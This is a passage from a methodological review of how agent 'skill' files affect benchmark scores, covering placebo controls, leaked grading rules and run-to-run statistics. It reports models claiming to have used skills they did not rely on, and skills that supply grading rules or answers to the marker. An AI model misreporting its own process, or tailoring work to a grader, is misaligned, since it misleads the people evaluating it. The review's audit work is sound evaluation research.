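So some of the loss seems to come from judging skills by topic. But the 4.35-point improvement amounts to only three of 69 runs for each of these models, and the researchers devised the new ranking after seeing how the candidates had performed.

*Skill-Venus* (2026), from a team at Ant Group, is closer to real use of a registry. Agents could search 965,000 skills at any point during a task, without limit, and the collection included the right skills for each task. The table gives the average percentage of test points that Qwen3.8-27B earned. The search column gives its scores with the worst and best of seven search engines.

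| Tasks | No skills | Searching | Right skills installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillBench-Venus-E (250 tasks) | 32.7 | 61.4 to 71.5 | 82.5 |
| SkillEval-v1 (100 tasks) | 68.8 | 71.8 to 73.5 | 81.5 |

With the best search engine, Qwen3.8-27B kept 78% of the gain from curated skills on SkillBench-Venus-E and 37% on the other set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 kept 30% in the comparable condition of the earlier study. The discovery losses were fairly similar, at 11.0 and 8.0 points for Qwen3.8-27B and 11.1 for Claude. The share kept is higher on SkillBench-Venus-E mainly because curated skills add 49.8 points there. The Ant Group team generated those tasks from skills in the collection and kept only the tasks on which the skills had helped. A registry rarely has skills that fit a user's job so closely.

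On the 250 tasks, switching only the search engine changed the score by ten points. The gain from a registry therefore depends on the search engine as well as on the model and the skills. The team left SkillsBench out of its main experiments because agents rarely searched while working on it.

### What a small registry gain can mean

If an agent scores barely higher with a registry than without skills, the scores alone don't show why. The registry may have no useful skill for the task, the agent may have missed a useful one, or it may have found one and used it badly.

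To test whether the registry lacks a useful skill, an experimenter can add one that is known to work. This raised Kimi's score by 13.7 points, so Kimi's main obstacle was the lack of useful skills in the public collection. It raised Claude's score by only 1.7 points, and Claude opened a skill in 44% of those runs, which suggests that it missed much of what was available. The experimenter can check the records of each run to see whether the agent searched, whether the skill appeared in the results and whether the agent opened it. Forcing the agent to load the skill then shows how much it lost by not using it.

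If the score stays low even with the skill loaded, the agent may be using it badly. Jiang and colleagues had a language model classify runs in which the agent received a skill made for the task. In 10.0% of them, the main problem was that the agent misapplied or ignored the guidance.

If the agent scores low because the registry has no useful skill, the score could rise as soon as somebody publishes one. If the agent missed a useful skill, a better search engine or a user who installs the skill by hand could raise the score. If the agent had the right skill and misused it, none of these changes would help much, and the low score is better evidence of a limit in the model or its harness.

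## Separating know-how from added text

A gain from a curated skill shows that an agent did better with the skill installed, but not why. Besides know-how, a skill adds text to the prompt, including a list of steps that may lead the agent to plan and sometimes encouragement to try harder. If a page of irrelevant instructions raised the score just as much, the gain could not be attributed to the know-how. Li and colleagues acknowledge that SkillsBench has no control condition with irrelevant text of the same length, so part of its average gain could come from the longer prompt.

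Researchers use several controls to separate these effects:

| Control | What the agent gets | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo skill | An irrelevant skill of similar length | Any added text changes the score |
| Content swap | The skill's name with a different procedure under it | The name is enough of a hint |
| Name swap | The skill's procedure under a different name | The procedure works only under its own name |
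| Paraphrase | The same procedure in other words | The gain depends on the exact wording |
| Model-written skill | A skill that a model wrote on the same topic | Any plausible procedure would do |
| Persistence instruction | A sentence telling the agent to keep trying | The gain comes from extra effort |
| Invented rule | A task governed by a made-up rule that only the skill states | The model already knew enough to pass |

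### Placebos and invented rules

*SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used both placebos and invented rules. Its library contains 216,938 skills, about half generated from research papers and technical documents and the rest collected from GitHub and ClawHub. Four models attempted each task in a single call, with any skill text pasted into the prompt. The models had no tools and never had to decide whether to open a skill, so they were not full agents.

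On ordinary programming and data-processing tasks, one arm received the three skills whose titles best matched the task's keywords, and a placebo arm received three irrelevant skills of matched length. Sha and colleagues also wrote 260 small tasks with invented rules, such as a custom checksum, and 18 tasks that require specific facts from real skills in the library, such as the dose of a reagent in one experiment. The table gives pass rates in percent.

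| Model | Ordinary, no skill | Ordinary, retrieved skills | Ordinary, placebo | Invented rule, right skill | Real skill, right skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96 | 96 | 96 | 98 | 67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 83 | 84 | 72 | 72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 93 | 91 | 91 | 100 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93 | 92 | 93 | 99 | 61 |

On the tasks in the last two columns, every model scored 0% with no skill, with the placebo and with retrieved skills.

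Retrieved skills did no better than placebos on the ordinary tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 77 fewer of the 1,979 tasks with the retrieved skills than without them, and 57 fewer with the placebos, so most of the harm seems to come from the added text.

This is only weak evidence against skills in general. The models already passed 87 to 96% of these tasks, and the analysis left out subject areas where a model had passed no tasks unaided, which is where a skill could have helped most. The search also used only titles, and on the 18 real-skill tasks it returned unrelated skills even though the right ones were in the library. The skills it retrieved for the ordinary tasks may therefore have been little more than a second placebo. No arm gave the models a skill known to fit an ordinary task.

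The invented rules give a much clearer result. A model can't work out an arbitrary rule from a longer prompt or extra effort, so the rise from 0% must come from the skill's content. The 0% is by design, so the more informative figure is how often a model applies a rule it has just read. Haiku failed more than a quarter of the time when given the rule, so the score still partly reflects the model.

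The 18 real-skill tasks show that published skills can contain facts these models don't produce unaided. But the models only had to find those facts in the text and repeat them, which Sha and colleagues describe as narrow recall. Nobody tested whether the same facts would help an agent finish a piece of work. In ordinary benchmarks, the rule a model can't guess may exist only in the test script, and giving the model that rule is different from giving it expertise.

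### Text of the same length

*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Huang, 2026) compared skills with placebos. An agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one skill for each of four kinds of work: cleaning data, querying databases, running statistical tests and producing reports. Each skill had a placebo about setting up office supplies, with the same layout and a token count within 1%. Nine model configurations, all now old, attempted 56 tasks, each in a single call with the skill or placebo in the prompt.

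The pass rate was 68.3% with no skill, 67.5% with the skill and 66.9% with the office-supplies text used as a control. The difference between the skill and the control was 0.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.2 to +3.4. Removing the worked examples, the reference notes or both left the average between 67.3% and 68.5%. The skills made the prompts about 4.5 times as long and had no measurable benefit.

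The control is most useful on the data-cleaning tasks, where the pass rate fell from 57.1% to 50.8% with the skill and to 52.4% with the office-supplies text, which contained no advice about data. These drops amount to eight and six results out of 126, so both may be chance. Huang suspects that general advice in the skill overrode the task's instructions. In one case, the task asked for missing ages to be filled with the median, but the output copied the previous value, as the skill recommended. This surely happened in some runs, but since the pass rate also fell with the office-supplies text, conflicting advice explains at most a small part of the average loss.

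Huang did not test a skill written by an expert. Only 17 of the 56 tasks had an unaided pass rate between 30% and 80%, so it is unclear whether the test would have detected the effect of a good skill. The experiment is better evidence about one model's quickly written skills than about skills in general.

A placebo can itself change a model's behavior if it concerns the same activity as the skill being tested. Chettupalli and Narahara C. tested a published skill for AP news style against a placebo of general advice on news writing, which contained none of the style rules. The Nemotron model followed the AP rule on the word "over" in 15 of 43 news items with the placebo and in 1 without it. For a rule on sums of money, the counts were 11 of 42 with the placebo and 1 without it. The general advice had apparently prompted the model to use a style it already knew. Chettupalli and Narahara C.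 conclude that a placebo meant to have no effect should concern an unrelated activity. Comparing a skill with a placebo about the same activity instead shows whether the specific rules add anything to general advice.

When removing skills improves an agent, the shorter prompt might be the reason. *Not All Skills Help* (2026) reports an improvement from hiding the skills that had scored worst in earlier trials on similar tasks. Hiding the best-scoring skills instead lowered performance by 4.7 points, so a shorter prompt alone can't explain the improvement.

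### Swapping names and contents

A skill's name can be a hint. In *Skill Use or Skill Theater?*, Hu, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested the name and the procedure separately on 300 logic problems with made-up vocabulary. The correct skill, called Forward Chaining, is to start from the given facts and apply the rules one at a time until reaching the answer. The name swap gave this procedure the name of another logic skill, while the content swap kept the name and replaced the procedure. They also tried a paraphrase, an irrelevant skill from another subject and a misleading version that allowed the model to apply rules backwards.

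Only three of the twelve models gained more than 3 points from the correct skill. The table shows those three and GPT-5-mini, with changes in percentage points from the no-skill score.

| Model | No skill (%) | Correct | Paraphrase | Name swap | Content swap | Irrelevant | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 29 | +52 | +56 | +50 | −1 | 0 | +50 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 39 | +49 | +47 | +43 | +7 | +2 | +46 |
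| Qwen2.5-14B | 57 | +17 | +14 | +16 | +1 | +1 | +15 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −19 |

For these models, nearly all of the gain came from the procedure. That gain remained when the name or wording changed and disappeared when the procedure changed.

The models may still have known the procedure. Half the statements were true and half false, so guessing would score about 50%, yet GPT-5.4-mini scored 29% without a skill. A score that low suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer, perhaps because it didn't work through the steps. A skill that tells it to apply the rules one by one may only have prompted it to do something it could already do. The misleading version of the skill kept the instruction to work in steps and helped almost as much, which fits this explanation. However, GPT-5-mini, which needed no help, did follow the bad advice and lost 19 points.

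On 283 competition mathematics problems, the correct skill changed six models' scores by −2 to +3 points. Any gain was too small to attribute to any part of the skill.

On logic problems, models' claims to have used a skill did not predict whether the skill changed their answers. Hu and colleagues asked the models after each answer whether they had used the skill, and compared the reply with the effect of removing it. The models claimed to have used the skill in 95% of runs, but removing it changed the answer in only 32% of those runs, about the same as the 34% across all runs. A separate model that judged the written reasoning did no better, at 31%. Teams of models given no skill still named a skill or its source in 77 to 100% of cases.

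### Rewording a skill

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents*, tested paraphrased skills with full agents. They rewrote the official skills for 30 SkillsBench tasks in four ways, using a list of each skill's contents to check that nothing essential was lost or added. Each model attempted every task five times in each condition. The table gives pass rates in percent.

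| Version of the skill | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 26.0 |
| Official | 67.3 | 50.7 |
| General principles | 58.0 | 52.0 |
| Procedure | 61.3 | 44.0 |
| Procedure with one worked example | 62.0 | 45.3 |
| Detailed checklist | 58.7 | 45.3 |

Every version added 18 to 36 points, so the gain doesn't depend on one wording. The differences between versions were much smaller. GPT-5.5 scored 0.7 points higher with the checklist than with the general principles, while DeepSeek scored 6.7 points lower. Adding a worked example raised their scores by 0.7 and 1.3 points, respectively. With 30 tasks, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 8 to 16 points, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from better wording. GPT-5.5 scored 5 to 9 points lower with every rewrite than with the official skill. The rewriting may have lost something useful,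 but each of those differences could also be chance.

Xu and Wu didn't include a placebo arm, so they can't rule out that some of the gain comes from having any skill installed.

A more drastic change of form can sharply reduce an agent's success. Quan and Liu also gave their economic-data agent the raw record of a successful run on a matching task, in place of the skill made from such runs. The agent succeeded 7.0% of the time, compared with 41.0% with no skill. It tended to stop early, averaging about 8 steps instead of 20. The record contained a working example of the job, so relevant information isn't enough if the agent can't tell which parts apply to the new task. Quan and Liu note that the record also differed from the skill in length and layout, and either may have contributed.

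### Telling the agent to keep trying

A skill may also help because it gets the agent to do more. Hwang, Xuan and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use*, tested this explanation on tool graph memory, a related kind of stored know-how that records which tool followed which in past successful runs, then suggests two tools to try next. They ran one such system, H-EPM, on ToolSandbox, a benchmark of conversations in which the agent has to call tools. They then replaced the suggestions with random tools, removed the suggestions, or dropped the memory and told the agent not to answer or give up until it had tried the available tools. The table gives average scores out of 100.

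| Condition | Mistral Small 3.2 | gpt-oss-20b | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 54.5 | 57.9 | 58.8 |
| Suggested tools | 60.3 | 62.0 | 55.4 |
| Random tools | 57.1 | 66.3 | 55.3 |
| Suggestions removed | 60.2 | 63.3 | 59.8 |
| Instruction to keep trying | 59.4 | 64.5 | 62.1 |
| Correct tool always suggested | 68.2 | 64.3 | 66.6 |
| Written advice | 62.0 | 63.0 | 62.0 |
| Written advice and instruction | 67.1 | 67.5 | 64.0 |

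The plain instruction beat the suggested tools on two of the three models and came within a point on the other. It also required almost no extra calls to the model, while H-EPM made 2.7 times as many calls as the agent without a memory, averaged over nine models. Most of H-EPM's gain therefore seems to come from the agent making more attempts. Hwang and colleagues read the Mistral runs that failed without H-EPM but succeeded with it, and found that its suggestion was correct at only 30% of the decisive moments.

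Good suggestions would have helped more, as the row with the correct tool shows for Mistral and Gemma. The result therefore reflects this memory's contents and doesn't show that guidance is useless.

The written advice is closer to a skill: notes on what to do and what to avoid, which a model distilled from past runs. On its own, the advice scored within about three points of the single sentence on every model. Comparing the advice only with no memory would have made several points look like the effect of know-how, when the sentence could also have produced them. Combining the two gave higher scores than either alone, so the advice seems to add something beyond persistence.

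SkillsBench has no condition that tests the effect of persistence alone, but extra effort probably can't explain most of the gain from skills. In OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.7 improved with skills while using fewer tokens. Li and colleagues also found that every family of models improved without taking much longer per task.

### Skills a model writes for itself

A self-generated skill has the same format and topic as a curated one and also lists steps, but its know-how comes from the model. If self-generated skills helped as much as curated ones, the gain from curated skills would come from writing down and following a procedure, since the model already had the know-how.

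Li and colleagues tested this in two sessions. In the first, an agent received the task and Anthropic's skill for writing skills, with instructions to write skills for this type of task but not to solve it. In the second, a new agent attempted the task with only those skills installed. The table gives pass rates in percent.

| Model and harness | No skills | Self-generated | Curated |
|---|---|---|---|
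| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Models scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with self-generated skills than with no skills. Li and colleagues' own audit of selected runs gives several reasons not to conclude from this that the models lack the know-how.

In 10 of 12 audited runs in Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never listed, read or mentioned the generated skills. Those runs can't be used to judge the quality of the skills. They also don't explain most of the drop in scores, because an agent that ignores a skill should score about the same as an agent without one. The few missing runs would account for at most about 3 points of Gemini's drop and 1 point of GPT-5.5's, even if all of them counted as failures. The audit covered only runs selected for extreme differences between conditions,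 so it may have missed the usual cause.

In Claude Code, both sessions took place within the same run, so writing the skill could use up time needed for the task. On one task, converting a 3D model to another file format, the first agent produced a correct file but left it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task. The run ended before the second agent produced anything, so it counted as a failure even though the model had the know-how for the task.

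Some generated skills were wrong, at least according to the test. For a task on calculating an object's mass from a 3D scan, the model wrote that the measurements were in millimetres and added a script to convert them. The next agent ran the script without checking it, and its answer was off by a factor of a thousand. The curated skill warns against this assumption. But the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to also accept millimetres, so the failure may have been partly due to a flaw in the test.

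The most successful generated skill is no better as evidence, because it was closer to an answer key than to a reusable procedure. The agent that wrote it could inspect the software to be repaired, and wrote down in it exactly which components were at fault. The next agent to use it passed every time, while agents with the curated skill always failed.

Other studies find that model-written skills help. In *SkillLearnBench* (2026), each of four methods for producing them raised average success from 10.2% with no skill to between 27% and 31%, compared with 74.5% for skills written by people. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reports the same ranking of no skills, model-written skills and human-written skills on that benchmark, whose tasks were chosen because they depend on skills. The low score without skills leaves far more room for improvement than in SkillsBench, so the two results aren't necessarily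 in conflict. On both benchmarks, model-written skills help much less than human-written ones.

When a model writes a skill from source material, a gain from that skill doesn't show that the model already had the know-how, because the source may have supplied it. In *SkillGenBench* (2026), models write skills from code repositories and documents. These skills help most when they contain precise procedures from the source that the model could not easily infer, and can do harm when they are incomplete or rest on wrong assumptions.

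### What the model leaves out

A more direct approach is to compare what an expert wrote with what the model writes on the same subject. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had each of six models write ten versions of a skill from a one-sentence description of the topic, without seeing the expert's version. They split the expert skills into thousands of small items, such as list entries or blocks of code, and used another model to judge how many of the ten versions contained each item.

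Each model then rewrote the expert's skill thirty times in a row, with instructions to find problems and improve it but no tasks or test results to learn from. Averaged over three benchmarks, the models kept 84.2% of the items in the expert's skill that also appeared in all ten of their own versions, but only 23.1% of those that appeared in none. On SkillsBench, pass rates fell by an average of 7.1 points after one rewrite and 14.6 after thirty. On a set of logic questions with the skill always in the prompt, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.4%, the same as with no skill.

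On SkillsBench, restoring the lost items that the model had never written itself recovered most of the lost pass rate, about twice as much as restoring the other lost items. Restoring all the lost items added more text but helped only about as much as restoring the first group alone. For these tasks, the skill's value seems to come mostly from content the model would not have written. Neither the length of the text nor the prompt to plan can explain that value.

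Drawing attention to a skill's unfamiliar content also helps. Guo and colleagues marked the unfamiliar items in the original skills and added a short note asking the agent to include them in its plan. This raised the pass rate by an average of 4.8 points. The skills' wording did not change, so the gain can't have come from new know-how, though some of it may have come from the request to plan.

Even so, a model may know something that it leaves out of ten short documents. In the SkillsBench flood task, the skill names the right statistical distribution. A model might well name it too if asked directly, yet not think of it while working. The skill would then serve as a reminder. If the model couldn't answer the direct question either, the skill would be supplying knowledge it lacked. The curated gain would be the same in both cases, and every control that compares only pass rates might also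 give the same result in both.

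## Skills that state the grading rule or the solution

A curated skill can also raise a score by giving the agent information specific to the task, such as most of the solution or a grading rule that the prompt omits. The agent without the skill may then fail only because it lacks that information, so the gain is poor evidence of how much the skill would help with similar work.

### Know-how and answers

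Li and colleagues require every skill in SkillsBench to offer expertise for a class of problems, never the solution to a specific one. A skill may not contain the task's filenames, paths or constants, the exact commands that solve it, references to its tests, or the expected output. Contributors are supposed to take skills from public repositories or their own professional experience rather than write them for the benchmark. An AI agent screens each submission for leaks, and the maintainers reject tasks that fail. A maintainer then spends at least 30 minutes on a review, which includes checking whether the skill would be useful for similar tasks elsewhere.

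A skill that lists the faulty components of the program to be repaired is clearly an answer, and a guide to building pivot tables in code is clearly know-how. Other cases are harder to classify because professional know-how often consists of a particular number or named standard, which may also be what the marker checks. One way to decide is to ask whether a specialist with only the prompt would produce something the marker accepts. If so, the skill supplies expertise that the agent lacked. If not, it supplies information about the marker. Li and colleagues similarly want a knowledgeable person to be able to solve each task without the skills.

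Other parts of their process work against that standard. The maintainers select tasks on which skills help, and a task with an unstated rule easily passes that filter because agents without the skill nearly always fail. Li and colleagues also advise skill authors to focus on "verifier-facing detail an agent cannot infer". Following that advice will raise benchmark scores, but most users' jobs have no hidden test script.

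### The flood-day task

Liu and colleagues object that SkillsBench skills are "hand-crafted to overfit" their tasks. In their example, the agent must find which river stations flooded and on how many days. One of the task's three skills explains how to download water levels from the US Geological Survey, another gives the web address of the National Weather Service's flood thresholds, and the third has code for counting flood days. Liu and colleagues argue that together the skills almost spell out the solution.

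This description conflicts with the case study by Li and colleagues, who credit the task's 66.7-point gain to a skill that names the right statistical distribution for flood frequency. Their account is probably wrong or out of date. None of the three skills that Liu and colleagues describe concerns a distribution. Public copies of two of them, SkillsBench's *nws-flood-thresholds* and ClawHub's *flood risk analysis flood detection*, are about comparing water levels with thresholds. So the gain isn't evidence that models need to be told which distribution hydrologists use.

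The three skills seem to comply with the benchmark's rules, because they contain no thresholds for particular stations and an analyst could use them unchanged on other rivers. But they cover every main step of the task, so they apply to a class of problems barely wider than the task itself. The gain mostly measures how well an agent follows nearly complete instructions.

The broader charge of overfitting doesn't hold for every task. Zhang and Long found three tasks where a skill recommends a different method from the reference solution, so those skills probably weren't tailored to the solutions. For the exam timetable, the skill's equations would need 245,436 yes-or-no variables just to choose exam slots, while the reference solution improves a rough timetable by trial and error. In a task on grouping images of Martian clouds, the skill's way of measuring distances would take about 24 minutes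 over the full search, compared with 23 seconds for the reference solution.

Anyone who runs SkillsBench with a live registry has to exclude public copies of the curated skill, or the agent may find one. The ClawHub copy even has the benchmark task's name in its title.

### Three rules missing from the prompt

In an audit from November 2026, Zhang and Long compared the prompts, reference solutions, markers and skills in SkillsBench. They found three tasks in which the skill supplied a rule that the marker enforced but the prompt omitted. The scores they report are averages over the public runs they analysed.

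| Task | What the prompt omits | No skills (%) | Curated (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake distance | The map projection to use | 3.8 | 71.2 | +67.3 |
| Protein measurements | That the workbook must contain calculated results as well as formulas | 9.3 | 79.6 | +70.4 |
| Flood days | Which threshold counts as a flood and how to compare a day with it | 1.5 | 69.7 | +68.2 |

In the earthquake task, the agent picks one earthquake from a catalogue and reports its distance from the nearest plate boundary. The prompt tells it to use the projections in GeoPandas, a mapping library, but doesn't name one. A projection is a way of flattening the globe onto a plane, and each one distorts distances differently. Zhang and Long calculated the distance in three ways and gave each result to the official marker:

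| Method | Distance (km) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Great-circle distance, along the surface of a sphere | 3,552.98 | Fail |
| Web Mercator, the projection used by many online maps | 4,152.56 | Fail |
| EPSG:4087, an evenly spaced grid of latitude and longitude | 3,878.27 | Pass |

All three methods picked the same earthquake. The grader accepts only distances within 0.01 km of its own figure of almost 3,900 km. An agent is unlikely to get that close without using the same map projection, which the skill names.

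The accepted answer is also roughly 9% longer than the true distance over the ground, because EPSG:4087 stretches east–west distances everywhere except at the equator. A careful geographer could follow the prompt, centre a projection on the earthquake to get the true distance, and fail. SkillsBench's *Geospatial Analysis with GeoPandas* skill raised the score on this task by teaching a worse method. The skill file has instructions to avoid writing great-circle formulas by hand and describes such methods as less accurate, although they are normally accurate to within about half a percent. It also includes a worked example that finds the earthquake on the Pacific plate furthest from the plate's boundary.

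The missing rule also seems to have led Li and colleagues, who created the benchmark, to misdiagnose an agent's failure. They blame an incorrect boundary coordinate for the agent's answer of 3,562 km. But the agent had used a great-circle formula, and its answer is only 9 km from the great-circle distance that Zhang and Long calculated. The choice of method accounts for almost all of the difference from the accepted answer.

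The protein task asks for formulas in an Excel workbook. Excel saves each formula with its latest result, but a Python program may save only the formula. The marker reads only saved results, so it treats cells without them as empty. Zhang and Long submitted two workbooks with the same 143 formulas. The one without saved results passed three of six tests, and the one with them passed all six. A specialist working in Excel would pass without thinking about this rule. Recalculating a workbook before saving it is also sensible general advice, so the flaw here is mainly in the marker.

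For the flood task, the skill specifies the National Weather Service's "minor" flood stage as the threshold and counts a day as a flood day if that day's highest water level reaches it. The prompt includes neither rule, yet the marker checks for exact numbers of stations and days. An agent that used the "moderate" stage or each day's average level could get different counts. A hydrologist might well choose the minor stage, since it is the lowest stage that counts as flooding, so this rule is the closest of the three to ordinary expertise. The evidence is also weaker, because Zhang and Long read the code but didn't run the marker on alternative answers.

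### The effect on the average gain

Zhang and Long averaged over *cells*, each of which is one pairing of a model and harness on one task. The three tasks make up 4% of the cells (66 of 1,531) but account for 17% of the total gain. Excluding them lowers the mean gain from 17.6 to 15.3 points. (The 17.6 differs from the benchmark's 16.6 because the audit covers a different set of runs and weights them by cell.) The same exclusion lowers the mean gain in Li and colleagues' published results from 16.6 to about 14.8 points.

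Dropping the three tasks removes the effect of the missing rules, but it also removes any real benefit from their skills. The skills also explain how to fetch data and do the calculations, and nobody knows how much of the gain came from that help. If the three tasks stayed in the average and their skills added nothing once the prompts stated the rules, the mean gain would be a little under 15 points. Either way, these tasks can't explain most of the benchmark's average gain. They matter much more to anyone who cites the largest gains as examples of what skills can do, since all three are among the ten tasks that improved most.

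More cases may exist, because Zhang and Long did not audit every task fully. They name two other tasks with very large gains as the next to check. One involves replaying a language model's cache and rose from 0% to 78.1%, and the other is the intrusion-detection task, which rose from 7.4% to 75.9%. They also cleared two suspected cases. In one, the marker reads only saved spreadsheet results, like the marker in the protein task, but it first runs a program that recalculates them, so reading the code alone could easily have led to a false accusation.

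Zhang and Long show in their tests that following the missing rule can turn a failure into a pass, whatever the skill's author intended. They do not claim that anyone wrote the skills to match the markers.

### Running the tasks again with corrected prompts

To separate the effect of a missing rule from the rest of the skill, an experimenter can state the rule in the prompt and run both arms again. If N and C are the original no-skill and curated scores, and N′ and C′ are the scores with the corrected prompt, then

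gain due to the missing rule = (C − N) − (C′ − N′)

In an invented example, an agent scores 4% without the skill and 70% with it. When the prompt is corrected to state the grading rule, the agent scores 50% without the skill and 74% with it. The gain falls from 66 points to 24, so the missing rule accounted for 42 points of the original gain. Both arms need the corrected prompt because an agent with the skill installed may never open it, and so may never see the rule.

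Zhang and Long have released corrected prompts for all three tasks but have not tested agents with them. Results for the flood task may be hard to interpret. A prompt that gives the threshold, the daily statistic and the comparison also includes some of a hydrologist's expertise, so the gain from the skill could be smaller partly because that expertise has moved into the prompt.

Changing the marker would sometimes be better. The protein marker could recalculate the workbook before reading it, and the earthquake marker could accept the true distance within a reasonable tolerance. Correcting the earthquake prompt instead would make the test fair, but agents would still have to give the wrong distance to pass.

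For future tasks, Zhang and Long recommend that maintainers either list every rule the grader enforces in the prompt or openly label the conventions that an agent has to get from a skill. They suggest using software to compare the grader's constants and function calls with the prompt, then running the grader on any suspicious case.

### How other studies check for leaks

The risk is greater when a model revises a skill after seeing test results. In *SKILLREVISE* (2026), a model writes a skill, an agent attempts the task with it, and the model revises the skill up to three times using the grader's feedback. The system keeps the best version. With GPT-5.5, this raised the number of SkillsBench tasks solved from 31 to 53 out of 86. Each skill was scored on the same task that supplied the feedback, so a leaked answer would count as an improvement.

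The researchers therefore checked a sample of the final skills by hand for answers, fixed filenames and values, facts about hidden tests, and repairs that would work only on the original task. A skill was allowed to tell an agent to find a file's location, but not to state the location. They found no direct answers, but they acknowledge that feedback from the marker can still encourage overfitting to its visible checks. In a separate tally of 122 revisions with GPT-5.5, overfitting was the main problem in 2 and a secondary problem in 10.

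This audit could miss a skill that reveals an unstated grading rule. It allows reusable advice about formats and tolerances that the marker checks, which would include "use EPSG:4087 for distances". The researchers also gave GPT-5.5's revised skills to four other models, and all four improved, but they were tested on the same tasks, where a leaked answer would have helped them too. Testing each skill on a similar task with different data and a separately written marker would be more convincing.

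Information can also leak into the baseline arm, which makes the treatment look less useful. *Self-Reflective APIs* (2026) compares error messages that give agents different amounts of help. The researchers found that the baseline messages already contained the answer. Fixing the messages did not widen the gap between the arms, and they then found that the task prompt contained the answer too. They warn that this can happen whenever the same people write a task and its grader, because they may describe success in the task using the grader's terms.

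Their audit script takes the accepted values from the marker's code and searches for them in everything the agent can read. Someone auditing skills could search the prompt and the skill separately and flag any value that appears only in the skill. The search would still miss the protein task's rule, which depends on how the marker opens the workbook rather than on a particular value.

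## How many runs a reliable difference needs

Even with a complete prompt and a fair marker, an agent may pass a task once and fail it the next time. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested twelve combinations of model, harness and randomness setting, running each one ten times on the same 500 programming tasks. The best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Setting the randomness to zero didn't remove the variation, because small rounding differences in the computation still change some of the model's words. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different plans. About a fifth of Khoeurn and colleagues' text-to-SQL tasks changed outcome between identical runs.

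A two-point gain from one run per task could therefore easily be due to chance. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a true difference of 2 points takes about 9 runs of the whole benchmark per arm, and that detecting a difference of 1 point takes about 36, because the number of runs needed quadruples when the difference halves.

### Comparing the arms task by task

Tasks differ a lot in difficulty, but much of that variation cancels if both arms run on the same tasks and the experimenter subtracts their scores task by task. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from testing compressed versions of language models. If two versions each answer about half the questions correctly but disagree on only 10% of them, treating their scores as independent overstates the uncertainty of the difference by a factor of about 2.2. Agents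 vary more from run to run, so pairing scores by task probably helps less.

Three runs of one task also provide less information than one run of each of three tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends averaging each task's runs and calculating the uncertainty from those averages. Li and colleagues instead calculated their SkillsBench intervals as if the 261 results in each arm (87 tasks, three runs each) were independent. They also calculated a separate interval for each arm's score, which doesn't give the uncertainty of the gain.

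A *paired bootstrap* gives a confidence interval for the gain. A computer draws tasks at random from the benchmark, with replacement, until it has as many as the original, so some tasks can appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the gain on the drawn tasks, using the same draw for every arm, and repeats this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Dong and colleagues plan to use this method in SkillBuffBench, but it can't make up for a shortage of tasks. Their four tasks allow only 35 different draws, so the intervals will be crude.

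*McNemar's test* needs one pass or fail per task in each arm. It ignores the tasks on which the arms agree and asks whether the rest split more unevenly than coin tosses would. Guo, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents*, ran a model on 240 questions, once with a relevant skill and once without. It was right both times on 204 questions and wrong both times on 6. It was right only with the skill on 23, and only without it on 7. If the skills had no effect, a split as uneven as 23 to 7 would occur about 0.5% of the time. (The evidence is slightly weaker than that, because every twelve questions shared a skill.)

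Measuring a skill's effect requires counting losses as well as gains. In *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026), agents with a basic skill solved 36 tasks that they had failed without it, but failed 13 that they had solved (p = 0.001). Automatically optimized versions of the skill then gained another 57 tasks but lost 62.

A *label-shuffling test* can handle several runs per task and partial scores. If a skill has no effect, the "with skill" labels are arbitrary. The test therefore shuffles the labels among one agent's runs on the same task and recalculates the gain, many thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the observed one.

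### Are the losses in SkillsBench real?

Zhang and Long applied the label-shuffling test to 8,769 public SkillsBench runs, which cover 83 tasks and 1,531 cells. A cell is one agent on one task, with at most three runs per arm. Testing 83 tasks at once will produce some false alarms, so they set the threshold to keep the expected share of false alarms among the flagged tasks to 10%.

Thirty tasks showed a significant gain and none showed a significant loss. Thirteen tasks had a lower average score with skills, but the smallest p-value among them was 0.14. The largest average drop was 13.3 points, on a task about reading vital signs from radar, where five cells got worse, two improved and eight stayed the same.

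Li and colleagues also found losses of at most 7.4 points on 13 tasks, in their somewhat different set of runs. Their account of how skills hurt may be right for those runs, but the losses might not recur if the same agents ran again. Zhang and Long had two batches of runs for eight of the 13 tasks on which they found losses, and on four of those eight, one batch showed a loss and the other a gain. A control-engineering task went from a gain of 14.3 points to a loss of 9.7 with identical skill files. The batches used different models and harnesses, so chance may not explain the whole reversal.

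Among individual cells, 206 had a lower score with skills. Whether a cell can show a loss depends on its unaided score:

| Unaided score | Cells | Lower with skills | Same | Higher with skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 921 | 0 | 519 | 402 |
| Between 0% and 100% | 400 | 135 | 69 | 196 |
| 100% | 210 | 71 | 139 | 0 |
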